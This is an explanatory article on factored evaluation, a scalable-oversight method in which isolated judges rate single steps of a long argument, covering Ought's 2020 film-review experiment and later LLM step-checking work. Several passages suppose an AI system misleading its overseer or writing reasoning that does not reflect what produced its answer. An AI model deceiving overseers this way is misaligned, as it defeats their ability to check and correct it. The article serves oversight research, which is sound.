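# Checking Long Arguments One Step at a Time: Factored Evaluation, Disagreement Among Judges, and the Auditing of AI Reasoning

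## Why split the checking of an argument among many judges

Factored evaluation is a method for checking a long argument by dividing it into single inferences and giving each one to a different judge, who rates it without seeing the rest. Whether the whole argument passes depends on the combined ratings. The judges can be people or AI models. The research nonprofit Ought described the method under this name in a 2019 talk, *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*. Most of the interest in it comes from AI safety researchers, who expect that people will have to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too specialised for any one person to check.

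Suppose a city has to choose between two tram lines. An AI system reads all several hundred pages of the planning documents and writes a long argument that Line A will carry more passengers than Line B. An official has one afternoon to decide whether to believe it. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) list designing a transit system among the tasks "beyond human scale", meaning that a single person can neither do the task nor take in enough of the material to judge how well someone else has done it.

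The official can't easily judge the answer while ignoring the argument, because the real test is a passenger count some years after the line opens. Ought illustrated the general problem with a patient choosing between laser eye surgery and glasses. Someone who asks experts an open-ended question can't easily check the outcome, which may take years to appear, and can't check the experts' full reasoning either, because the experts were asked precisely for knowing more. Judging the answer by how good it looks is risky too. In a 2020 *Writeup* of experiments at OpenAI, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues imagine a layperson who pays a physicist according to how good the answers look, and they expect the physicist to give lazy and incorrect ones.

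*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a hypothetical proof, thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics that the judge has never studied. It includes the statements that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, followed by the conclusion that this free functor is unique. A judge who knows no category theory can't tell whether the first three statements are true, but can still see that the conclusion follows from them. Irving and colleagues expected the example to make readers uneasy, and they asked whether people are good at checking logic in words they don't understand, a worry that also applies to factored evaluation.

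If a proof is written in a formal language, a computer can do this checking. Software can also turn an informal proof into formal subgoals and check those exactly, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the formal theorem may not match the informal claim. An argument about tram passengers has no agreed formal version, so judges have to check it.

### Steps, premises and claim trees

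A *step* is one inference, from stated premises or evidence to one claim. The *premises* of a step are the earlier claims or the evidence that it relies on. A *claim tree* lays out a whole argument as a root claim, the subclaims that support it, and the evidence under each subclaim. An invented tree for the tram case might look like this:

- Root claim: Line A will carry more passengers a day than Line B.
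  - Subclaim 1: More people live and work near Line A's stops than near Line B's.
    - Evidence, page 112: "41,000 residents live within 500 metres of a Line A stop. For Line B the figure is 26,000."
  - Subclaim 2: Trams will run at least as often on Line A as on Line B.
    - Evidence, page 240: "Both lines will run every six minutes."

This tree has three steps, each of which goes to a different judge. The first judge sees the quotation from page 112 and rates how likely Subclaim 1 is, given that quotation. The second does the same for the quotation from page 240 and Subclaim 2. The third sees the root claim and the two subclaims, but not the quotations, and rates how likely the root claim is if both subclaims are true. These questions follow those in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), in which William Saunders and colleagues at Ought tried the method on arguments about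 film reviews.

The judge with page 112 ought to object, because the quotation counts residents, while the subclaim is about people who live *and work* nearby, and the offices might all be along Line B. The judge can notice this without reading the other several hundred pages. The judge of the root claim may correctly give a high rating, because *step validity* concerns only whether the premises, if true, would establish the claim or make it likely. The root claim then has an *inherited error*, meaning that its own step is valid but depends on a bad step lower down. Somebody therefore has to collect the ratings. The strictest method is the *weakest-link rule*, under which the tree passes only if every step passes.

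A language model's *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning text it writes before its answer, is usually running prose that seldom marks which earlier sentences a given sentence relies on. A person or another model therefore has to cut it into steps and find each step's premises before any judge can start. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that checks informal mathematical solutions by sending their steps to model judges in parallel, according to how each step is justified. A computation judge redoes the calculation from scratch, and a citation judge checks that the cited result exists and applies. Every judge's prompt includes a warning that language models fabricate things and an instruction to look for errors.

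### Where the idea came from

The method is one application of *factored cognition*, the hypothesis that many workers can do hard thinking together even if each handles only a small piece and knows little about the rest. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded Ought to work on machine learning for deliberation, according to a grant page by its funder, Open Philanthropy.

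Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, explains the hypothesis with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, and you may delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy is as able as you are and also gets 15 minutes, but runs so fast that you see its answer immediately. If each copy then gets 100 helpers of its own, the two rounds put 10,100 helpers on the question, each working for at most 15 minutes. The question is which problems they could solve together.

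The thought experiment comes from *iterated amplification*, Paul Christiano's scheme for training AI. A person splits a question too hard to answer alone into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the results. The model then trains on the combined answers until it can produce them directly, and the improved model helps with harder questions. Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2019) gives a small example. A system can't directly answer whether salt or sugar is more soluble in water, but it can explain how to measure solubility and give the amounts of table salt (360 grams) and sugar (2 kilograms) that dissolve in a litre of water. A person can answer the original question by asking the system for those three facts.

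The scheme depends on a person with several copies of the model doing at least slightly better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues argued that this is likely for real tasks, since organisations often outperform individuals, but their experiments didn't test it. They trained models on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a hand-written program instead of a person to split them up. By their own account, the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

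Ought studied that gap with human participants and no machine learning. Evans (2020), in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, described the aim as learning whether amplification and related schemes are viable. Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control* had proposed a test in which people play both parts, with a few experts in some field and a judge who doesn't understand it. According to the same page, human experts may "play nice" or may not be very good at deception, so success with people would not show that the method works with AI.

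Ought's participants at first split up tasks to do them. In March 2019 Ought switched to splitting up the evaluation of finished answers, and *What we do and why* (2019) gives the reasons. Checking is often easier than doing, as with a completed Sudoku. Experts, human or machine, can produce their answers however they like, provided someone can evaluate the result. Developers also need judgments of better or worse to train a model by reward. And splitting up any task of interesting complexity had turned out to need enormous trees of subtasks. Christiano was less sure that evaluation is the easier problem. In *Capability amplification* he calls the gap between judging experts' arguments and solving problems from scratch "probably only superficial", because people who can evaluate arguments can also build them together much more easily.

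In Ought's early set-up, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between two experts' answers to a question about a music review. One expert was honest and the other was trying to deceive. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions. Each question went to a new judge, who saw two competing answers and could ask further questions, so the tree of questions grew large. One tree went on for over two months, through 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, without reaching an answer. One strategy from these games was to have the experts write out a complete hierarchical argument in advance, as in the claim trees of 2020, so that the judges have a fixed number of steps to check.

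### What isolation adds

The method most similar to factored evaluation is *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems take turns making short statements in favour of their own answers, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A debate follows a single line through the tree of possible arguments, and the opponent chooses which points to challenge. It therefore needs few judgments, but it only works if the opponent can find the flaw. Factored evaluation checks every step in the tree, so nobody has to know in advance where the flaw is, but this takes a great many judgments.

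Ought thought the main difference from debate was what the judge reads, since judges in a debate usually look at the entire exchange before they pick a winner. But this is a difference of degree. Irving and colleagues considered a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at a time, and suspected that people would judge less well this way. In the later debates of Barnes and colleagues, each round narrows to one disputed claim from the round before, and the judge rules mainly on the last round, going back to earlier ones for context.

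Barnes and colleagues' reason for narrowing is also a good reason to isolate judges. In their free-form debates, the dishonest debater often took control of the "narrative flow" and steered it away from the weak part of the case. A judge who sees only one step has no such narrative to follow. Such a judge often doesn't know the final conclusion either, which might reduce what psychologists call *belief bias*, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Irving and colleagues list that bias among their worries about debate. These benefits are plausible guesses, and isolation could also backfire. Barnes and colleagues describe dishonest debaters who broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were each true. A judge who sees only one of those claims would have trouble noticing the faulty breakdown.

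Small, separate tasks can also supply training data for machine learning. Ought wanted models to learn how people deliberate, and the only concrete way it knew to get the data was to record people thinking in explicit actions with little context. Its 2022 tutorial, also titled *Factored Cognition*, describes such splitting as a prerequisite for making the reasoning of large language models explicit, so that people can supervise it more easily. Training a model on judgments of its steps, and not only of its final answer, is now called *process supervision*.

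### The case in five premises

The case for factored evaluation is itself an argument with several premises. Its conclusion is that an overseer can rely on the judges' combined verdict about an argument that the overseer has not read. It needs all of the following:

1. A false conclusion leaves at least one bad step that a judge can recognise. This fails if every step looks sound and the fault lies in what the tree leaves out, such as a page on which the planners say that Line A will close at weekends.
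2. A judge can assess a step from its premises alone. This fails if the meaning of a claim or quotation depends on text that the judge can't see.
3. Competent judges largely agree about steps. This fails if a step's rating depends on who happens to receive it.
4. The overseer can combine step verdicts into a reliable verdict on the whole. This fails if small rates of error pile up over many steps, or if all the judges tend to make the same mistake.
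5. For AI systems, the written steps are the reasoning that matters. This fails if something other than the written text produced the model's answer.

Part of premise 1 follows from logic. If the conclusion is false, some step is invalid or some piece of evidence is wrong, because strictly valid steps from true evidence can't lead to a false conclusion. But logic doesn't guarantee that a judge will recognise the bad step, and in an argument about trams most steps make their claims likely, not certain. Premise 4 is a separate problem from splitting the argument. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reviews several methods that break a claim into local checks and finds that they don't settle when enough checks have passed to accept the claim.

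An official needs premise 5 when reading the text to find out *why* the system recommended Line A, perhaps suspecting a reason that the system didn't write down. The official is then relying on the *faithfulness* of the chain of thought, the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the answer. Premise 5 isn't needed if the official only wants to know whether Line A will carry more passengers, because the argument is good or bad regardless of how the system came to write it.

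## The 2020 experiment with arguments about film reviews

In January 2020 William Saunders and colleagues at Ought published an experiment that tested factored evaluation on complete claim trees. They used human judges and no machine learning, so their results bear only on the first four of the five premises. Each argument had one to five steps and was about a single film review. Ought started with small arguments because its earlier experiments had been hard to finish and even harder to interpret.

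### Ought's earlier experiments

In the first group experiments, in late 2018, participants divided up the work of answering questions rather than checking answers. Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. They broke each question into subquestions and usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, and they solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought was still confident that the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, and described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

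The 90-second limit kept the pieces small but made people frantic. Ought concluded that it would be better to limit how much text each person could read and write, and did so in later experiments. The first participants were also unusual because they already knew the research background, such as what amplification is and what it is for. Stuhlmüller confirmed this and said that Ought planned longer experiments with paid contractors.

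Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe a looser experiment from the same autumn in *Solving math problems by relay*. In it, 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of math problems that require some code. Each player had ten minutes before handing the notes and code to someone new. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The relay players spent a total of 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. In the longest chain, of 41 players, one wrong line of code remained to the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole turn to read what others had tried.

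Goldhaber and Evans drew few conclusions about factored cognition from this, since the players were inexperienced and had divided their effort among too many puzzles. But the 41-player chain shows why someone might want to assign checking as a separate job. The players all had a reason to advance the solution, but nobody was assigned to check that one line.

In 2019 Ought moved to its games about music reviews, in which judges questioned an honest and a deceptive expert. It had hoped that good ways of questioning the experts would emerge as people tried to win. But many of the strategies players found were fitted too closely to the rules of the game, and even skilled players sometimes picked the wrong answer because they misread a question. The trees of questions were also enormous, so to finish them Ought introduced a version in which the two experts agreed to explore only one path, which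 makes the game much more like debate. By October 2019 it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. It decided that its own staff would now devise the strategies and test them on very small trees first. It also decided to have several people do each piece of work, so that one person's mistake could not decide the result.

### From a review to a set of ratings

The 2020 experiment followed that plan. For each trial, an "expert" read the whole of a randomly chosen review by the American film critic Roger Ebert, which was the only expertise required. The expert wrote a root claim about the review, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations", and had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then built a claim tree to support the claim, even when they believed it was false.

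A second expert, who had also read the review, added *rebuttal quotes*, passages meant to show that the review didn't support a claim or that the first expert had quoted it out of context. The second expert could only quote and could not explain what was wrong, a restriction that turned out to be very important.

Each root claim came in three versions. At *depth 0* the judge saw only the claim. At *depth 1* the judge saw the claim with quotes for and against it. At *depth 2* the tree also had subclaims between the quotes and the root claim, and averaged 4.2 steps. A judge saw one step, stated a credence from 0% to 100% that its claim was true given the material shown, and wrote an explanation.

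At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their credences into one number by taking a percentile. If four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A low percentile gives more influence to the most sceptical judges. The step passed if the number was above a chosen threshold, and Ought then applied the weakest-link rule to decide whether the whole tree passed.

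The procedure can go wrong in two ways. A *false acceptance* passes a tree whose root claim is false, and a *false rejection* fails a tree whose root claim is true. (Ought calls them false positives and false negatives, but other researchers use "positive" for the discovery of an error, which reverses the terms.) Three measures summarise the results:

- *Precision* is the share of accepted claims that are true.
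- *Recall* is the share of true claims that the procedure accepts.
- *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right.

Ought cared most about precision, because an overseer who believes a bad argument is usually worse off than one who rejects a good argument and has to ask for a better version.

The experts produced 51 trees about 51 reviews. Ought analysed the 49 trees that had at least four judgments on every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. The judges made 2,722 judgments in all, 1,552 of them on the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees.

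### What the judges could detect

Judges who saw only the root claim couldn't tell whether it was true. Their median credence was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of the 51 claims right, slightly fewer than expected from guessing. This control shows that the judges couldn't answer from their knowledge of the films or from the wording of the claims, so any success at the other depths must have come from the evidence in the trees.

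For each depth, Ought then searched for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%:

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
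| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

(The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, although the analysis was supposed to cover 49. The discrepancy is too small to change the picture.)

At depth 2, the procedure accepted eleven claims, of which ten were true, so an overseer could put some trust in an acceptance. Rejections were much less reliable, because 14 of the 38 rejected claims were true. The procedure's accuracy was 0.69, a modest improvement over the 0.51 that someone would have achieved by rejecting every claim without reading anything.

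The depth-0 column is a reason to be cautious about all three. These judges were guessing, yet the search found a setting with perfect precision, because that setting accepted only two claims and both happened to be true. A search through many settings will usually find one that looks good on the data at hand. This must also account for part of the figures for depths 1 and 2, and nobody can say how much without testing the same settings on new trees.

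Some evidence for a real effect depends less on the search. Ought scored each step by the 25th percentile of its credences and found the lowest-scoring step in each depth-2 tree. That step scored below 25% in nine of the 25 trees with false root claims and in one of the 24 with true root claims. If ten trees were drawn at random from the 49, nine or more would have false root claims less than 1% of the time. Ought may have noticed the 25% line only after plotting the data, but the gap is large enough to suggest that judges could find bad steps in some arguments. In the other 16 trees with false root claims, no step scored that low.

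A depth-1 tree has a single step, so its judge does the whole evaluation from a few quotes. The experiment tests the splitting of an argument only at depth 2. Judges at depth 2 accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than judges at depth 1, and Ought says that its results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that people can tell true claims from false ones using short quotes and rebuttals, but hardly any that dividing the argument into more steps helps them do it.

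### How far the judges disagreed

Ought had expected to need several judges per step to smooth out occasional mistakes, but it found much broader disagreement. Judges' credences for the same step were often spread over much of the scale, even though they had all read the same few lines of text.

Judges also leaned towards "true". For most steps the average credence was above 50%, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. The judges did give higher credences to true claims than to false ones. Some true claims got high credences from nearly everyone, but no false claim got low credences as consistently. The judges found the false claims less obviously false than the experts had thought they were.

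The weakest-link rule relies on a bad step standing out, but here a bad step typically had a middling or favourable average and a few low ratings. Ought notes that averaging the credences would have led to more false acceptances, which helps to explain why the best setting at depth 2 used the 1st percentile. With seven or eight judgments per step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest judgment. A depth-2 tree received about 32 judgments on average, and a single very sceptical one could be enough to reject it.

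Other settings gave quite different results on the same depth-2 judgments:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

At a precision of 0.90, one accepted claim in ten is false, and at 0.60, four in ten are. The second setting is a fairly natural choice for someone who hasn't seen the data, since it calls a step valid if about three quarters of the judges think it more likely true than false. An overseer who chose it in advance would have accepted many false claims. Ought mapped the whole range of settings and found few with both high precision and high accuracy. It called the method "brittle" in its current form, even for arguments of a few steps.

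The judges' disagreement about film reviews counts against premise 3, that competent judges largely agree about steps, but it doesn't settle the matter. Ought suspected that its instructions had left participants unsure what to do, and suggested trying an even simpler task, such as judging arguments about arithmetic. A test with clear instructions and simple material would show whether the disagreement was a fault of this experiment or a problem for the method. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly objects that schemes for supervising AI assume a single human can give a clear and correct judgment on each piece of a task. It predicts that human experts will still disagree about some pieces of hard research tasks.

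### Bad arguments that passed

To find out what had gone wrong, Ought read through the mistaken verdicts at the middle setting, with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It lists nine false acceptances. (The precision of 0.60 that it reports for this setting fits eight, another small slip in the counts.)

One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". Its supporting quotes were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these quotes will reasonably think the activists are teenagers. But the reviewer was using "kids" and "brats" as insults for immature adults in their twenties, as other parts of the review make clear, for instance by mentioning that one activist is a college graduate.

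Ought describes the pattern in terms of probabilities. Call the claim *S*, the quote *q* and the full text of the review *t*. Then:

- P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, so the claim is fairly likely given the quote alone.
- P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1, so the claim is very unlikely given the quote and the rest of the review.

The judge who gives a high rating here has answered the question correctly, but was not shown enough of the review. This is a failure of premise 2, that a judge can assess a step from its premises alone. The rebuttal quotes should have supplied the missing context, but a rebuttal had to fit into about 200 characters. Sometimes a 300-character quote would have been enough. In other cases the necessary context was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and no short passage could replace it.

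The second example went wrong differently. The root claim was that the reviewer is glad that a film's *political statement* has reached the world despite a ban in China. Four subclaims supported it:

1. The reviewer emphasises what the film says politically about Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
3. The reviewer describes a politically charged reception.
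4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading in spite of the ban.

The first three are about politics and the fourth is about the reviewer's excitement. The judges missed that none of them says the reviewer was excited *because of* the politics. The reviewer was actually pleased that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history.

Unlike the judges in the activists example, these judges had all the information they needed. They could see the root claim and all four subclaims, and a careful reader can tell from those alone, without opening the review, that the conclusion goes further than the premises. So the example is evidence against premise 1, which requires that a judge can recognise the bad step, not merely that one exists. It's also uncomfortably similar to an ordinary persuasive argument, in which several statements on the right topic make the point seem established.

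The second expert couldn't help much either. Film reviews don't say that the reviewer's enthusiasm has nothing to do with politics, so there was nothing to quote. Ought proposed to let rebuttals make claims of their own, backed by quotes and open to rebuttal in turn. This would probably have helped with the film banned in China, where one sentence of explanation is enough. But it would also remove the safeguard that the text judges see, even if misleading, is really in the review, and a dishonest critic could use a free-form rebuttal to talk them out of a sound step.

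Overlooked gaps of this kind contributed to eight of the nine false acceptances, and so did steps that were too complicated. Judges often had to weigh a quote against its rebuttal and then consider the exact phrasing of a claim. Ambiguous or figurative language contributed to the errors in three trees, and badly chosen rebuttals in two. Ought proposed dividing complicated steps further, which would make the trees bigger, and giving judges more practice. It hadn't tried any of its remedies and said it couldn't be confident they would work.

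### Good arguments that failed

There were twelve false rejections at the same setting. In half of them, the evidence for the root claim was ambiguous or indirect, so the expert couldn't build a convincing small tree from it. Ought gives the example of a review paragraph describing the indignities that the film's heroine, Ruth, puts up with. She looks after an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck behind a truck spewing smoke, and meets a friendly-seeming stranger who gives away the plot of the novel she is reading. Ought reads the paragraph as favourable to the film, but a tree made of short quotes loses this kind of evidence because no single sentence is much evidence of the film's quality.

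Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases better, since they leave room to discuss what a passage implies. This prediction may be right, but under the weakest-link rule, each extra step is also another chance to reject a true claim.

Mistakes by the people who built the trees contributed to eight of the twelve false rejections. Some chose insufficient evidence, some wrote vague claims, and some wrote subclaims that were more specific than the root claim required. The last mistake is easy to make. Suppose a true root claim needs only the subclaim that the reviewer liked the acting, but the expert writes that the reviewer liked the acting of the entire supporting cast. Judges may rightly reject that subclaim, and the root claim then fails too.

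The experiment also relied on an expert's own confidence to decide whether a root claim counted as true or false. When Ought reviewed the errors, it found that three of the nine false acceptances had root claims that weren't necessarily false, and five of the twelve false rejections had root claims whose truth was ambiguous. The correct answer was therefore in doubt for eight of the 21 mistaken verdicts, and some of the judges' apparent errors may have been the experts' mistakes. For future experiments, Ought proposed that several people review each root claim before anyone builds a tree for it.

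### How far the results generalise

Ought called its analysis exploratory and published a long list of its flaws. The most damaging flaw for the headline figures is that the researchers chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data. They had set a threshold beforehand, based on past work, but the set-up had changed so much that they no longer considered it useful.

Ought's own employees wrote both the claims and the trees, knew what the experiment was for, and were told to pick claims that a depth-2 tree would support best. The claims also had to stay close to the text, because a small tree can't support a long inference. Ought therefore didn't believe that its results applied to a broad set of claims, but it added, reasonably, that one would expect the method to have done better if the staff had been picking convenient claims.

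A bias could also have made the judges look better than they were. People without training in deception may be worse at arguing for false claims than for true ones, so judges could reject the false claims because the arguments were clumsy. Ought recommended checking for this. Arbital raised the same worry about human experts in general. A capable AI system trying to mislead its overseer might not make clumsy arguments.

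The comparison between depths 1 and 2 was uneven too. Judges saw up to 200 characters of rebuttals at either depth, but they saw up to 200 characters of quotes for a depth-1 claim and up to 400 characters of subclaims for a depth-2 root claim. Some of the extra text was standard wording that added no information. The difference should still have favoured depth 2, which makes the lack of a clear improvement more disappointing. But comparing two depths so close together may be a weak test, and Ought wanted to compare trees that differ more in size.

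Despite Ought's precautions, some judges could also have known something about the wider argument. The pool of participants was small, and many of them judged several steps of the same tree. Ought tried to avoid assigning people to the same tree more than once, asked them whether they had already seen something relevant, and discarded their judgments if they had. Nobody judged both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of a tree. Some steps had many more judgments than others. The instructions also changed slightly during the experiment, though Ought didn't think this had affected the results much.

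### No known replication

Ought wanted to show that the method's accuracy rises with the depth of the tree, and eventually to use it to evaluate claims about entire collections of books. But it had already ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, and it went on to build Elicit, which began as a software tool for forecasters and became a research assistant based on language models.

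Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI alignment, later commented on the LessWrong post where Evans had shared the results, asking whether this was Ought's final update on the subject. Dai thought the results did "not seem very conclusive" and wanted to know what had happened to the further experiments, and what this implied for alignment schemes based on factored cognition. In August 2022, a reader asked in the question-and-answer session *AMA Ought* whether anyone was still researching factored cognition outside Elicit. Ought's staff first replied that they weren't sure, then named three researchers interested in it, at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind.

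Ought continued to split up reasoning, but gave the pieces to language models. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow in which a person inspects a program made of many small language-model tasks, finds the part that fails, and improves it by splitting it further. This work doesn't replicate the 2020 experiment, because the person can see and repair the whole process, while a judge in the experiment saw one step of somebody else's argument.

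There appears to be no published replication with human judges. The most important question left open is whether a deeper tree helps judges more than a shallow one. Answering it would require more trees, claims from people with no stake in the result, and a percentile and threshold fixed in advance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* still treats a version of this question as open for research on AI alignment, where splitting up a task is useful only if people can judge the pieces more easily than the whole.

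## What a judge must see to assess a step

The second premise of the case for factored evaluation is that a judge can assess a step from its premises alone. Ought's false claim about high-school activists is a counterexample, since the judges would have needed the rest of the film review to reject it. Showing each judge more text could help, but a judge who reads everything is no longer doing factored evaluation, and extra text can also make judges less accurate. The important question is therefore how little a judge can see and still reach the right verdict.

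### Sufficient context

The *sufficient context* of a step is the smallest set of premises from which a judge can check it. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define the premises of a step in a written math solution by two conditions on a set of earlier steps:

- *Verifiability*: a judge can verify the step from this set alone.
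- *Minimality*: if any member of the set is missing, the judge can no longer verify the step.

Take the judge in the tram example who has only page 112's count of residents, 41,000 for Line A and 26,000 for Line B. Other pages of the planning documents could affect this judge in quite different ways. Here are three invented ones:

- Page 30 describes the seats in the new trams. This page only distracts.
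- Page 9 explains that the planners count everyone who lives or works in an area as a resident. This page supplies a missing premise. Without it, a careful judge will reject a sound step.
- Page 301 reports that 20,000 of the people near Line A are on an estate that the city will demolish before the line opens. That leaves 21,000, fewer than Line B has. This page overturns an inference that looked good.

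A judge doesn't need page 30 to assess the step on page 112. If page 9 is left out, the judge can at least see that something is missing and ask for it. But nothing on page 112 suggests that page 301 exists, so without that page the judge may confidently accept a bad step.

Mathematics is largely free of this last problem. If a claim strictly follows from its premises, it still follows when someone adds more premises. Further reading may show that a premise was false, but it can't break the inference. An inference that only makes its claim likely has no such protection. In Ought's activists example, the claim *S* was more than 60% likely given the quote *q*, and less than 10% likely given the quote and the full text *t*. Bayes' rule shows how much the rest of the text had to contribute:

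P(*S* | *q*, *t*) / P(not *S* | *q*, *t*) = [P(*S* | *q*) / P(not *S* | *q*)] × [P(*t* | *S*, *q*) / P(*t* | not *S*, *q*)]

Moving from 60% to 10% means going from odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of the claim to odds of 9 to 1 against it. For that shift, the full text must be 13.5 times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. That is strong evidence, and neither better training nor a larger panel could have made up for not having it.

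Arguments like this need a stricter condition on what the judge sees. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, take one from cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms keep themselves under control. Let *w* be the full source, *h*(*w*) the part that reaches the judge, and *a*(*y*, *w*) the correct verdict on a text *y* given that source. The selection *h* is adequate if the correct verdict depends only on the text and on what the judge sees, which means that some fixed rule *g* gives

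*a*(*y*, *w*) = *g*(*y*, *h*(*w*))

whatever the text and the source. Two sources that look the same to the judge must then deserve the same verdict. The two quotes about "kids" and "brats" fail this test because a critic could have used both in a review of a film about teenagers.

The condition, if taken strictly, is almost impossible to meet with an excerpt from a long document, because one can nearly always imagine another page that would change the verdict. In practice, whoever selects the excerpt assumes that the omitted pages contain nothing that would change it. Only someone who has read or searched those pages can sensibly assume this, so isolating the judges doesn't remove the need for a competent reader of the whole document.

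### Tracing errors through a chain of premises

Mathematical solutions are a good place to test premise 2, since their steps usually rely on a few earlier steps and nothing else. Mukherjee and colleagues turn an ordinary solution into a graph in which every step has links to its premises, and then check it with language models. Their algorithm has three stages:

1. **Extract premises.** For each step, a model reads the question and all earlier steps and lists the ones that the step relies on.
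2. **Check each step.** A model looks for calculation errors in the step by itself. It then looks for logical errors with only the step's premises in view.
3. **Trace inherited errors.** A program follows the links. If a step passed both checks but has a faulty premise, the program labels it an inherited error, which Mukherjee and colleagues call an "accumulation error".

An invented solution about eggs has four steps. Step 1 says that 12 boxes of 6 hold 62 eggs, which is wrong. Step 2 says that four cakes with 3 eggs each need 12 eggs. Step 3 subtracts 12 from 62 and gets 50, and step 4 says that 50 eggs make 25 two-egg omelettes. Only step 1 contains a mistake of its own. Step 3 inherits the error from step 1, step 4 inherits it from step 3, and step 2 is unaffected. The solution fails under the weakest-link rule with or without these distinctions, but labelling the steps this way shows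 an author what to repair. Many earlier methods discarded everything after the first mistake, which here would include the correct step 2.

The first stage matters most for premise 2. The judge may be unable to check a step if the model misses a premise, whereas an unnecessary premise only adds a little reading. GPT-4o found 94% of the premises in solutions to grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, and about 90% in solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried asking about each pair of steps separately, but this took far more queries, and the models tended to include premises of premises, which the step didn't directly rely on.

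To test the whole procedure, they had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, write solutions. They sampled some that reached the right answer and some that didn't, and had GPT-4o plant errors in correct ones, adjusting the later steps to match. Model judges then labelled each step as correct, wrong or an inherited error. In the ordinary set-up the judge saw all the earlier steps, and in the new one it saw only the premises that the same model had extracted. The table shows the percentage of steps labelled correctly on GSM8K, first with all earlier steps and then with premises only:

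| Model judge | Wrong solutions | Planted errors | Correct solutions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.8 → 65.2 | 75.3 → 86.7 | 98.3 → 99.8 | 68.5 → 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.4 → 74.5 | 77.0 → 86.2 | 98.6 → 94.7 | 71.4 → 81.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.9 → 54.6 | 57.7 → 76.7 | 91.9 → 65.4 | 58.6 → 64.5 |

The models improved most at recognising inherited errors. In the wrong GSM8K solutions, Llama 3.1 70B recognised 12% of these errors when it saw all earlier steps and 57.5% with the new procedure. GPT-4o's rate rose from 13% to 45%.

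When the models saw everything, they judged nearly every step correct, which explains their high scores on correct solutions. When they saw less, they found more errors but also rejected more sound steps, and the small model rejected a great many. On MATH, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on correct solutions fell from 91% to 51%, and its average fell too. Even GPT-4o's accuracy on correct MATH solutions fell by about seven points. If an overseer uses a weak model as an isolated judge, the harm from false rejections could therefore outweigh the benefit of finding more errors.

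The comparison doesn't show that isolation alone caused the improvement. The ordinary judge had to choose among all the labels in one answer, while the new procedure asked separate questions about calculation and logic and used a program to identify inherited errors. Some of the increase from 12% to 57.5% must come from that program, since a judge who recognises the original mistake no longer has to work out what depends on it. The labels, written by another model, OpenAI's o1-preview, are also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and found a problem with the premises in four and with the error labels in five. Planted errors were easier to find than the model's own mistakes, so tests that rely on planted errors will overstate a judge's ability.

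### Rewriting a proof into modules

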